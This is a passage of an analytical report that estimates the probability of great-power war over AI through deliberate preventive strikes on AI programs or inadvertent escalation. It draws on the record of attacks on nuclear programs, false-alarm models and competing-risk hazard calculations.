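In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than media coverage implied, because Iran had spread its facilities over many sites, might have hidden others, and had never fought an open war with Israel or the United States. No such attack came until June 2025, when Israel began a bombing campaign that US aircraft joined nine days later. Israel and Iran had fired missiles at each other in 2024, so one of the conditions Fuhrmann and Kreps relied on had already changed. A forecaster who uses these predictors should update their values every year.

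According to CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*, the 2025 strikes devastated the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and left few high-value nuclear targets. The United States and Israel nevertheless attacked again on February 28, 2026. They killed Iran's supreme leader and hit nuclear and military infrastructure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*.

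The 2026 attack is harder to classify than the 2025 one. Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) notes that the attackers called it "pre-emptive". But the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* reports that President Trump offered no evidence that Iran was trying to build a nuclear weapon, and that the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) saw no structured program to make one. If the nuclear program was the reason for the attack, the war was preventive. The attackers also killed the head of state, which suggests wider aims, so a strict coder might count the 2025 attack as preventive war and leave out the 2026 one.

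The attacks are also not independent. Murphy's *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, Iran had still not told the IAEA what had happened to the bombed sites or the enriched uranium stored there. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who think Iran may have enough left for up to 10 bombs after further processing. An attacker that leaves the key material behind has a reason to attack again, and surviving copies of AI models could create the same reason. Counting each raid as an independent case would overstate how many governments choose to attack, so the table counts each pair once.

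The raids of 1981 and 2007 did not lead to wider fighting, but both attacks on Iran did. Two wars from four attacks happens to match the illustrative 0.5 probability that a strike leads to major war. However, these were regional wars, and four cases are too few to establish the probability.

### Programs whose owners had nuclear weapons

China and the United States could both answer an attack on their data centres with nuclear weapons. Among the states in the table, Israel in 1967 and India in 1984 came closest to that position. Israel may have had a crude device, and India had tested one. The possible attackers held back in both cases.

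Fuhrmann lists only one attack on the nuclear program of a nuclear-armed state. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's undeclared weapons program, and missed by a wide margin. Iraq was already under heavy bombardment and wanted to draw Israel into the war, so this was not a preventive strike. No country has attacked such a program in peacetime, though some members of the American elite called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Moscow seriously considered hitting Chinese nuclear sites during the 1969 border crisis, five years after China's first test. Libya hoped to hit Dimona in retaliation for Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping.

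Statistical work on a larger set of conflicts fits this record. Robison and co-authors found that a state's risk of attack rises as it gets closer to a nuclear weapon and falls sharply once it has one. The fall matters more for the deliberate pathway, because the likely targets already have nuclear weapons. It would matter less if leaders came to think that a rival's AI could disable their own arsenal.

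Nuclear weapons may protect less well against hacking than against missile strikes. Horschig (2024), in *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, counts the 2022 cyberattacks on US national laboratories among attacks on nuclear programs. A forecaster should therefore start from a higher rate for sabotage, and for the hybrid cases that could follow from it, than for missile strikes.

### Why the United States did not bomb China's program

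The American debate of the early 1960s over China's nuclear programme is the closest case to AI in which a government decided against a strike. The two countries had fought in Korea, China was highly autocratic, and their foreign policies clashed, so all three conditions for an attack were present. President Kennedy feared that China's form of government and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had nuclear weapons. Officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Yet the United States did not act, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

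William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, traced the decision through declassified records. In 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against China's nuclear program, without success. A State Department analyst argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power too little to justify the dangers of a strike. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. But they agreed to seriously consider attacking the nuclear sites if the two countries began fighting for some other reason.

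Washington did not attack China when it was poor and had no nuclear weapons, so it seems less likely to attack now that China is rich and nuclear-armed. The weak point in this argument is that the analyst expected the Chinese bomb to change little, whereas a president who thought AGI would decide the future balance of power would expect to lose much more by not attacking. The case is therefore better evidence of how leaders fear escalation than of how they would value a lead in AI.

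In a crisis over Taiwan, a government that would never bomb a data centre in peacetime might do so once fighting had begun. Such a strike could make the war worse, but the model should not count it as the start of a preventive war.

### How the rate moves with the class

Horschig counts 70 attacks on nuclear programs since 1942, including assassinations, sabotage and cyberattacks as well as air and drone strikes. Assassination was the most common method. Georgia Tech describes a separate dataset of cases in which scientists were captured, threatened, injured or killed. It shows that at least four countries have used such methods against nine national programs.

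The table shows how much the choice of class affects the worldwide rate.

| Reference class | Events | Period | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, including covert ones | 70 | 1942–2023 | 0.85 |
| Strikes on facilities, in war or peace | 16 | 1942–2007 | 0.24 |
| Strikes outside an existing war | 4 | 1941–2026 | 0.05 |
| The same, on a nuclear-armed state's program | 0 | 1949–2026 | 0 |

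The four events in the third row are the raids of 1981 and 2007 and the opening attacks of June 2025 and February 2026. The first row is suited to estimating how often states interfere with each other's dangerous technology, and the third or fourth to estimating how often they start wars over it. A forecaster who used the first row to estimate the rate of war would set it about 18 times too high.

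Coders have to make choices even within a row. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. Fuhrmann and Kreps do not count this attack as a peacetime strike. Adding it would raise the third row from four events to five.

Trends also depend on the reference class. Seven of the 70 attacks Horschig counts came after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, more than in any earlier two-year period. But some are only alleged, and recent covert operations may be easier to find than old ones. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* identifies only early signs of a trend, and no major expansion in military action.

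All these rates are for the whole world. To get a rate for one pair of countries, the forecaster has to divide by the number of pairs in which an attack was possible. Jo and Gartzke's coded list of weapons programs by year is a starting point. It leaves out Egypt, whose ambitions never became a program. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) adds rules for identifying each country's adversaries. If an attack was possible in 10 pairs in an average year, the third row would imply a rate of about 0.005 a year for each pair.

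Some studies look beyond nuclear programs to shifts in power between states of all kinds, and they disagree about whether declining states start wars. Douglas Lemke's *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003) found little evidence that they do. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimated how far power was likely to shift and found that larger expected shifts made war more likely. No dataset records what leaders feared, so both studies used measures of national strength as a proxy, and different measures can give different results.

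These studies are more useful for adjusting a rate than for setting one. If two rivals had a 1-in-2,000 chance of war each year, and a large expected shift tripled it, the yearly chance would still be only 0.15 per cent. The starting balance may matter too. *Replication Data for: Unfair fights* describes a study in which preventive conflict was more likely when one side began far ahead, and transitions near parity were not especially dangerous. If that holds for AI, the United States and China are in less danger than a superpower and a weak challenger would be.

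*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches its rival's nuclear program and waits to attack until success seems imminent. Because the state sees the program imperfectly, it may be surprised by a finished weapon or fight a war by mistake. Robison's finding that risk rises as a program nears completion fits this model, but Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria do not, since neither country was about to build a bomb. A forecaster should assign more of the risk to the years just before a feared breakthrough, but leave some for an earlier strike.

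### Whether any war has been accidental

Experts dispute whether the reference class for inadvertent escalation contains any wars. Michael Howard wrote in *The Causes of Wars* (1983) that he had yet to find an accidental war. Evan Luard examined wars since 1400 in *War in International Society* (1986) and found none that began without at least one side intending it. The First World War is the best-known candidate, but Marc Trachtenberg argued in *History and Strategy* (1991) that leaders in 1914 knew that mobilising their armies meant war.

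This evidence suggests that states rarely drift into war without anyone deciding to fight. But it is weaker evidence against the inadvertent pathway, which also includes wars a government chose because of a false alarm. Luard would count a missile launch after a faulty warning as an intended war.

Preemptive wars are therefore a better class to count. Dan Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, found that only three of 67 interstate wars since 1816 were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. That rate, 4.5 per cent, is strong evidence against the idea that fear of being struck first regularly leads states to start wars.

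The share is higher for wars with great powers on both sides, at about 20 per cent. The period saw only about ten such wars, and two of them are among Reiter's three. This is a share of wars, not a yearly risk. Neither figure includes the many crises in which states feared an attack and waited.

Scott Sagan (1993) makes the main case for concern in *The Limits of Safety*, a study of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces. On the night of October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

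Sagan argues that such failures are hard to eliminate because complicated systems go wrong in ways their designers did not foresee, and because safety devices can cause trouble, as the alarm did. Organisations also have reasons to play down what happened. This does not contradict Howard or Luard, since there can be many dangerous incidents and still no accidental war, but it is hard to decide how much each fact should count.

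### What 80 years without a war can prove

Suppose that no great powers have fought a war that neither side chose in the 80 years since 1945. If the chance of such a war were p each year, the chance of 80 quiet years would be

(1 − p)^80

If p is 3.7 per cent, the chance of seeing no events in 80 observations is 5 per cent. A higher p would make that record even less likely, so 3.7 per cent is the upper 95 per cent bound. The rule of three, a shortcut, gives nearly the same answer, because 3 divided by 80 is 3.75 per cent.

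Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a bound. It adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, so zero events in 80 years becomes 1/82, or about 1.2 per cent a year. The probability of at least one event over the next ten years is then about 11 per cent.

The bound is more reliable than the estimate. Laplace's rule assumes, before any evidence, that every yearly probability from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. It therefore gives 1.2 per cent a year for any event that could have happened in the past 80 years but did not, such as a war between Portugal and Japan. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, gives 0.6 per cent from the same record.

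Eighty years without an inadvertent war are also weak evidence for choosing between low rates. At an annual rate of 0.4 per cent, the illustrative figure for inadvertent war, the chance of no such war in 80 years is about 73 per cent. At a tenth of that rate, the chance is about 97 per cent, so the record favours the lower rate only slightly.

The count of zero depends on how the forecaster classifies the Korean War. China and the United States fought each other there from 1950, and the RAND study of escalation treats China's entry as its main example of inadvertent escalation. If the forecaster counts this as a great-power war that neither side chose at the outset, the record contains one event. Laplace's rule then gives 2.4 per cent a year, and the upper bound rises to just under 6 per cent. A forecaster interested only in nuclear war can leave Korea out and keep the count at zero.

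The formula also applies to the deliberate pathway. No state has carried out a peacetime strike on a nuclear-armed rival's program in the 77 years since the first Soviet test, which gives an upper bound of 3.8 per cent a year for the whole world. But Fuhrmann names only three cases in which leaders or officials favoured or considered such a strike, against the Soviet Union, China and Israel. Zero strikes in three cases gives an upper bound of 63 per cent, so we can infer almost nothing from history about what a government would do once it had begun to consider an attack.

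### Adding false alarms to the record

Near misses can narrow the range of estimates because they are much more common than wars. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses near misses to estimate how often the United States or Russia might launch missiles after a false alarm.

Their model follows an alarm through the American warning system. When a sensor reports a possible missile, operators hold a conference to check it. If a second type of sensor confirms the report, as when radar confirms a satellite warning, they hold a second conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they call a third, at which the president decides whether to launch. In a crisis, an unresolved alarm from one type of sensor may be enough. The model treats alarms as random events, multiplies their rate by the chance of failure at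 each later step, and adds the results for each route to war. It repeats this calculation 10,000 times with different inputs to show the uncertainty.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-level alarms | 43 to 255 a year | US data, 1977–83 |
| Second-level alarms | None in four years, two a year in three | US data, 1977–83 |
| US–Russian crises | Most likely 0.02 a year, at most 0.06 | One to three in 50 years |
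| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that an alarm reaches the president, and that a leader then launches | A wide range | Safely handled alarms, with Laplace's starting assumption |

Barrett and colleagues estimated a mean of about 2 per cent a year and a median of 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the mean fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

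Crises therefore account for about half the risk in the main version, even though, with these inputs, the two countries would be in a crisis only about 0.16 per cent of the time. An analyst who measured how well the system worked only on ordinary days would miss about half the risk.

A simplified calculation for one country shows where the result comes from. At the average rate of 1977–83, about 32 second-level alarms would have occurred in 37 years. If none reached the president, Laplace's rule gives a 1/34 chance that the next one will. Multiplying by the yearly rate of 0.86 gives about 0.025 alerts a year that reach the president. Only one alert is publicly known to have reached a president, when Russia's early-warning system mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile in 1995, and it ended without a launch. Applying Laplace's rule to that one case gives a one-in-three chance of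 launch per alert, or about 0.008 launches a year.

The one in three is the weakest number in the chain because it reflects having almost no data rather than any knowledge of how presidents behave. If the forecaster thinks a leader would launch after only one such alert in 100, the rate falls to 0.00025. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise readers to give more weight to ranges than to particular values.

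They also compared the model with the historical record. Zero wars in 37 years gives an upper bound of 8 per cent a year on the probability of war. Their estimates fall well below that, but so would almost any reasonable estimate. Better data on alarms would allow a stronger test, but the US command that runs the warning system has not published its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

### Whether near misses are reassuring

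A system that has handled hundreds of false alarms safely might deserve more trust because of that record, and the simplified calculation partly supports this view. If there had been only 16 second-level alarms instead of 32, the yearly rate of alarms would halve. But with fewer safe outcomes on record, the estimated chance that the next alarm reaches the president would rise from 1/34 to 1/18. The estimated rate of top-level alerts would therefore fall only from 0.025 to 0.024 a year. When every alarm ends safely, doubling the number of alarms barely changes this estimate.

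The stage at which someone caught the error is more informative than the number of errors. US operators held about 143 first-level conferences a year in 1977–83 and fewer than one a year at the second level, so the first check stopped more than 99 per cent of alarms. If the next check were equally good, only about 0.005 alarms a year would reach the president, a fifth of the figure from Laplace's rule. But an error that reaches the last check, as the false report on the Chinese ship did in spring 2026, is much less reassuring than one caught early.

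Sagan's work suggests that if one fault can defeat several safeguards together, past incidents in which the safeguards worked separately are poor evidence about the next one. A forecaster should therefore record how many checks an error passed, which one caught it, and whether any remained. If the error was caught only by a last-minute intervention, such as by an officer on a runway, the incident should raise the estimate for inadvertent escalation.

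### How far the past applies to AI

Military AI may change the risk so much that older records no longer apply, but discarding them would leave almost no data. Using only the past five years, which had no wars, gives an upper bound of 45 per cent a year, and Laplace's rule gives 14 per cent. Hardly anyone believes the risk is as high as either figure.

A compromise is to count older years at a discount. If the most recent five years count in full and each of the 75 years before them counts as half a year, the record amounts to 42.5 years. Laplace's rule then gives an annual probability of 2.2 per cent, with an upper bound of 6.8 per cent. If each older year counts as a tenth, the figures are 6.9 and 21 per cent. The estimates rise because discounting leaves less evidence, not because there is evidence that AI is dangerous. AI could equally have made war less likely by catching human errors.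 To narrow the range again, researchers would need to collect data on AI incidents and use it to estimate the chain of events from an incident to a misreading, a missed correction and a war.

For the deliberate pathway, the forecaster can adjust the historical rate for one difference at a time, perhaps starting from 0.005 a year for a pair of hostile states. Suppose the forecaster divides this by four because the target has nuclear weapons, and doubles it because leaders may fear AGI more than they feared an early nuclear bomb. The result is 0.0025 strikes a year. Multiplying the earlier inputs, a 4 per cent chance of a near-breakthrough and a 10 per cent chance of a strike, gives 0.004.

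The evidence doesn't justify such close agreement between the two figures. Dividing by 20 instead of four would give 0.0005, and there are too few cases involving nuclear-armed targets to tell which divisor is right. If forecasters write down each adjustment before multiplying, readers can at least see which one affects the answer most and try a different value.

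## Combining the two estimates, and what a single pooled figure gets wrong

The illustrative starting rates, 0.002 a year for deliberate preventive war and 0.004 for inadvertent war, are hazards, which medical statisticians have a standard way to combine. They call heart disease and cancer competing risks because a patient who dies of one can't later die of the other. Deliberate and inadvertent war are competing risks in the same sense, because once A has bombed B's data centres and B has retaliated, the two countries' first war can no longer be an inadvertent one in the strait.

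### Adding hazards before converting them

For each pathway, the forecaster multiplies the hazard by the number of years it lasts, then adds the results. The probability of at least one war over the period is

P = 1 − exp(−total)

where exp(−total) is the chance of peace throughout. *Statistical models versus machine learning for competing risks* gives the same formula for the chance that a patient has avoided every cause of failure up to a given date. It works by chaining together many short periods of peace. With a combined hazard of 0.006, the chance of getting through one year without war is about 0.994, and the chance of getting through ten is about 0.994 multiplied by itself ten times, or 94.2 per cent. The formula gives the same answer. The ten-year total is 0.06, so P is 5.8 per cent.

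Converting each hazard to a probability before adding them gives a slightly high total. Over ten years, the deliberate hazard alone implies a probability of 1.98 per cent and the inadvertent hazard alone 3.92 per cent. These add up to 5.90 per cent, but the correct figure is 5.82 per cent. The difference is the product of the two probabilities, because addition double-counts the histories in which both wars would have happened.

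The gap between the sum of the two estimates and their combined probability is trivial here, but it grows with the risk. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) estimated a 14.3 per cent chance that the Cold War would have turned nuclear through a major military provocation in a crisis, and a 34.9 per cent chance that it would have done so through a mishap that one side mistook for an attack. These add up to 49.2 per cent, but Lundgren's combined figure is 44.3 per cent.

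*Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* explains that a probability for one cause alone describes a hypothetical world in which the other cause can't occur, and that even this interpretation holds only if the causes are independent. The hazards for the two pathways can be added without assuming independence, as long as each is the rate in years when neither war has yet begun.

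### A decade with a dangerous window

Suppose that a rival seems close to a breakthrough for two of the next ten years, and the deliberate hazard rises fivefold to 0.010 in those two years. Suppose also that reviewers miss twice as many AI errors throughout the decade, which doubles the inadvertent hazard to 0.008.

| | Eight ordinary years | Two-year window | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 8 × 0.002 = 0.016 | 2 × 0.010 = 0.020 | 0.036 |
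| Inadvertent | 8 × 0.008 = 0.064 | 2 × 0.008 = 0.016 | 0.080 |
| Both | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.116 |
| Deliberate share | 20% | 56% | 31% |

With a total of 0.116, the probability of war is 11.0 per cent, nearly twice the original 5.8.

### Averaging the changes

A forecaster who has kept only a pooled estimate of 0.006 a year cannot adjust the two risks separately. If one risk rose fivefold and the other twofold, the forecaster might take the shortcut of averaging the multipliers to 3.5 and applying that to the pooled estimate. The ten-year total would then be 0.006 × 3.5 × 10 = 0.21, which gives a probability of war of 18.9 per cent.

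This shortcut applies the fivefold rise to all ten years, although the rise lasts for only two, and gives both pathways equal weight, although the inadvertent hazard started out twice as large. Correcting only the weights lowers the multiplier to 3 and the probability to 16.5 per cent. Correcting only the timing lowers them to 1.9 and 10.8 per cent, so timing accounts for nearly all of the error in this example.

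The weights can matter more in other cases, and the pooled estimate can be too low instead of too high. If the inadvertent hazard rose fivefold for the whole decade while the deliberate hazard stayed the same, the correct probability would be 19.7 per cent, but averaging the multipliers 5 and 1 would give 16.5 per cent.

The averaging error matters even though the starting rates could be wrong by a factor of ten. When Lundgren halved or doubled seven of the model's inputs at once, the 44.3 per cent estimate moved to anywhere between 7.3 and 91.2. But if both starting rates are ten times too high, the correct answer for the decade with a window is 1.2 per cent and the shortcut gives 2.1. The forecaster would still be exaggerating the effect of the new developments, which is often what people most want to know.

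### When the danger comes

A forecaster could get the ten-year total right and still mislead people about particular years. A total of 0.116 spread evenly is 0.0116 a year, or a 2.3 per cent chance of war in any two-year period, but the chance in the dangerous window is 3.5 per cent.

The flat figure also obscures which kind of war is more likely at a given time. The deliberate pathway accounts for 56 per cent of the hazard during the window, 20 per cent in an ordinary year, and 31 per cent over the decade as a whole. An official who relied on the ten-year forecast during the window would therefore think inadvertent war about twice as likely as a deliberate strike, when the deliberate strike is the more likely of the two. In an ordinary year, the same official would overrate the deliberate pathway.

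The ten-year probability is 11.0 per cent whether the dangerous period starts next year or in year nine, so nobody can use it to tell when that period has started. The forecaster has to publish a hazard for each year, or at least say what would mark the start of the period.

Lundgren's model of the Cold War shows how much a hazard can vary over time. It assumes that from about 1976 the superpowers were under pressure to launch on warning, meaning to fire as soon as sensors reported incoming missiles. Outside crises, the modeled risk of nuclear war by mishap is 0.06 units a year before 1976 and 1.60 units a year from then until 1989. The average over the whole Cold War is about 0.5, roughly nine times the earlier figure and a third of the later one. These values rest heavily on Lundgren's judgments about individual incidents, but even a much smaller jump would make the average a poor guide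 to either period.

### Learning from a near miss

A pooled estimate is also harder to update correctly when news arrives. The false report on the Chinese ship in spring 2026 is evidence about how often AI tools mislead analysts and how late reviewers notice, but it is almost no evidence about whether Washington or Beijing would attack the other's AI program. It should therefore raise the inadvertent estimate and leave the deliberate one largely unchanged.

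With the original values for the inadvertent pathway, newspapers should report a near miss about once every seven years. Suppose the forecaster treats that expectation as equivalent to having seen one near miss in seven years, and one then occurs in the eighth. The estimated rate rises from one in seven years to two in eight, an increase of three quarters. If the inadvertent hazard rises in proportion, it goes from 0.004 to 0.007 a year. Adding the unchanged 0.002 for deliberate preventive war gives a ten-year probability of 8.6 per cent.

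A forecaster with only a pooled estimate would raise the whole estimate by three quarters, to 0.0105, and get a probability of 10.0 per cent. That would wrongly imply that an analyst's trust in a chatbot had raised the chance of a deliberate strike from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent.

A single incident can change an estimate substantially. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had no hard evidence that the alarm was false but told his superiors that it was. Lundgren counts this as the only mishap in 66 years that one side mistook for an attack, because under Soviet procedures the alarm should have been passed up the chain of command as real. Excluding it lowers the estimated chance of nuclear war by mishap during the Cold War from 34.9 to 14.6 per cent. The 14.3 per cent for war through provocation does not change, because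 Lundgren estimated it separately. A reader who thinks Petrov was simply doing his job properly can remove the incident and see exactly what changes.

A near miss could still affect the deliberate pathway indirectly. If Chinese leaders had concluded that the false report was a pretext, they might have come to see conflict with the United States as inevitable, which would make a preventive attack more attractive. The available reaction suggests otherwise. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes a Chinese academic who blamed putting speed before verification. The article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, so it is weak evidence of what leaders privately believe, but it gives no reason for a large adjustment to the estimate for preventive war.

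Feng also notes that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. If it was a commercial product, the incident is better evidence about analysts' habits than about tools the armed forces have tested. Which it was affects how far to raise the estimate for inadvertent escalation, but not the estimate for deliberate preventive war.

### Causes that the pathways share

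Some developments should move both estimates. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, write the total yearly rate as

λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

Here λ_T is the rate of events that could provoke an intentional first strike, and P_T is the chance that such an event does so. λ_F is the rate at which a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack, and P_F is the chance that it then launches. This split differs somewhat from the one between deliberate and inadvertent war, because λ_T P_T includes crises and conventional wars that escalate against both sides' wishes. Tension between the two states raises all four terms. If it doubled each of them, both products and their total would quadruple.

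An AI race could similarly affect both risks. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would speed up the automation of warfare and so leave less time for decisions in a crisis, which affects the risk of inadvertent escalation. It would also feed fears that the balance of power was shifting, which affects the risk of deliberate preventive war. Governments can't count AI capability as they count missiles, so they could easily disagree about who was ahead.

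Suppose the forecaster thinks the coming decade has a 20 per cent chance of being tense and an 80 per cent chance of being calm. The hazards below are ten-year totals.

| Decade | Chance | Deliberate | Inadvertent | Total | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 20% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 31.6% |
| Calm | 80% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| Weighted average | | 0.036 | 0.080 | 0.116 | 10.2% |

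The average hazards are the same as in the decade with a two-year window, but the probability of war is 10.2 per cent instead of 11.0. It is lower because the hazard in the tense decade is so high that some of it would fall after a war had already started. The difference is small. More importantly, the tense decade accounts for about 62 per cent of the probability of war, although it has only a one-in-five chance of occurring.

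A near miss can therefore change the estimate of deliberate war. If incidents of some kind are twice as likely in a tense decade as in a calm one, seeing one raises the chance that the decade is tense from 20 to 33 per cent. The average deliberate hazard then rises from 0.036 to about 0.053, and the probability of war rises to 13.8 per cent. A confrontation between warships that both governments had ordered into the area might well be that kind of incident. A chatbot's mistake about a cargo probably isn't, because the software would make it about as often in calm times. For each incident, the forecaster should write down how many times as likely it is in a tense decade as in a calm one, since this ratio determines how much the incident changes the deliberate estimate.

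Other conditions raise only one of the two hazards. Lundgren estimates that a crisis like the one over Cuba carried a 7.2 per cent risk of nuclear war by mishap and a 7.5 per cent risk through provocation. If the same crisis had happened when both sides were under pressure to launch on warning, the mishap risk would have been 31.9 per cent, while the provocation risk would have stayed at 7.5 per cent.

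Each pathway can also raise the risk from the other. Suppose B learns during the two-year window that A is considering a strike, and puts its forces on higher alert, which doubles the inadvertent hazard again, to 0.016. The ten-year total rises from 0.116 to 0.132, and the probability of war from 11.0 to 12.4 per cent. A forecaster who estimated the two pathways in isolation would miss this increase.

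In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, a study of how smaller wars could lead to catastrophe, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) say that leaving out interactions between pathways "cuts both ways". Treating pathways as separate understates the risk if they reinforce each other, but it may count the same danger more than once if a common factor drives them. They identify shared factors, such as shorter decision times and great powers' perception of threats, but don't try to calculate the net effect. Barrett and colleagues had a similar difficulty with false alarms. Their model assumes that a nuclear terrorist attack would coincide with a US–Russian crisis only by chance, though they acknowledge that terrorists might deliberately attack during one.

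### Entering hybrid cases once

Double counting is most likely in hybrid cases. If A sabotages B's data centre, and B mistakes the damage for the start of an invasion and goes to war, one forecaster might list the war under deliberate attacks on AI programs and another under misperceptions. Someone who merged their lists would count the war twice.

The remedy is to give hybrids their own entry, as a chain in which each step depends on the one before. Kempkey and colleagues use such a chain for small wars that draw in great powers. They multiply the rate of small wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that this leads to escalation, and the chance that efforts to de-escalate fail. For sabotage of an AI program, the equivalent is

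attempts per year × chance that the victim sees an attempt as the start of an attack × chance that war follows

With illustrative values of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.25, the hazard is 0.001 a year. Adding it to the starting rates gives a ten-year total of 0.07 and a probability of 6.8 per cent. Counting it under both pathways would raise the probability to 7.7 per cent. The deliberate rate of 0.002 already excludes sabotage, so the forecaster only needs to remove from the inadvertent count any incidents that begin with sabotage.

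A separate entry matters even more when conditions change, because changes to both pathways can affect a hybrid. Suppose governments attempt sabotage five times as often in the two-year window, for the same reason that open strikes become more likely. Suppose also that careless review of AI output makes victims twice as likely to misread an attempt throughout the decade. The hybrid hazard is then 0.002 in ordinary years and 0.010 in the window, which is ten times its starting value. Over the decade it adds up to 0.036, the same as for open strikes, and raises the probability of war from 11.0 to 14.1 per cent.

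If the forecaster had filed sabotage under the deliberate pathway, only the fivefold rise would have applied, and sabotage would have contributed 0.018. Under the inadvertent pathway, only the doubling would have applied, and it would have contributed 0.020. Either way, the estimate would have left out about half of the added risk.

The multipliers can be applied to other factors only if their causes also affect those factors. If the inadvertent hazard had doubled because navies were sending out twice as many patrols, victims would have been no more likely to misread sabotage, and the second factor should have stayed at 0.2.

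Chains of probabilities like this give wide ranges. Baum and colleagues describe one that Martin Hellman built in 2008 for a nuclear war that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. From the historical record, Hellman estimated 0.06 initiating events a year, a third of which become crises. The last two steps, from crisis to the use of a nuclear weapon and from there to full-scale war, have never happened, so he gave each a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. Multiplying the four numbers gives about 0.0002 to 0.005 a year, a 25-fold range. Sabotage of AI programs has even less of a historical record, so a single figure such as 0.001 should come with a range at least as wide.

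A case recorded as 70 per cent deliberate because its motive is unclear should also be counted once in the total, with 0.7 in the deliberate count and 0.3 elsewhere.

### When a single figure is enough

A pooled figure is adequate if the change under study multiplies both hazards by the same factor and the reader wants only the total, as an insurer pricing cover for war of any origin might. If both starting hazards double for ten years, the cumulative hazard is 0.12 whether the pathways are calculated separately (0.04 + 0.08) or pooled (0.06 × 2), and the probability of war is 11.3 per cent.

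Medical researchers face the same choice when they combine several outcomes, such as kidney failure and death, into one measure of whether a drug works. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* (Bellos, Marinaki and Benetou, 2026) examined 38 such measures from eight trials. In one trial, the drug lowered the rate of a combined outcome, worsening kidney disease or death from cardiovascular causes, by 28 per cent. For cardiovascular death alone, the estimated reduction was 16 per cent, and the margin of error included no effect. The most common outcome has the most influence on the combined result, even if it is not the one patients fear most. Similarly, a pooled estimate of war mainly reflects whichever pathway has the larger hazard, and a large change in the smaller one may barely alter the pooled figure.

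*Understanding the Use of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Trials* suggests two checks before trusting a combined outcome: whether biology gives reason to expect similar effects on each part, and whether the trial measured those effects precisely enough and found them similar. A forecaster can apply the first check to war by asking whether a development affects the risk through leaders' fear of a future shift in power, through errors and haste, or through both. The second check cannot be done because no AI-driven war has happened by either pathway. The case for pooling therefore rests on an argument about mechanisms, which the forecaster should state.

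A pooled figure is most misleading when a change lowers one risk and raises the other. Baum and colleagues note that keeping nuclear forces on high alert is thought to deter attack but makes an accidental launch more likely. Suppose such a change halved the deliberate hazard to 0.001 and raised the inadvertent one to 0.005. The pooled forecast would stay at 0.006, although five sixths of the risk would now come from inadvertent war.

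## Checking which pathway a published forecast measures

Published forecasts offer a check on the illustrative hazards, provided the reader knows which wars they cover. Four questions help to establish that:

1. What event resolves the forecast, meaning what has to happen for it to come true?
2. Does its wording include both pathways?
3. What evidence did the forecasters see?
4. Can a reader split the figure afterwards?

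Forecasts with similar titles can concern very different events. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier surveys of nuclear risk whose results, converted to yearly rates, range from about 0.05 to 2.2 per cent. The lowest is the chance that nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity, and the highest is the chance of any nuclear attack.

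To split a published estimate between preventive war and inadvertent escalation, a reader needs information from the forecasters, such as the share of the risk they assign to each. Dividing the total without that information produces a new forecast.

### Fourteen routes to nuclear war

The 2018 model by Baum and colleagues contains 14 routes to nuclear war. Six begin with a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis short of war, each of which can escalate intentionally or inadvertently. In the other eight, a state launches because it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack on it has begun. Four of those start with a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as a terrorist bomb, and four with a false alarm, such as a misread military exercise or a faulty computer chip.

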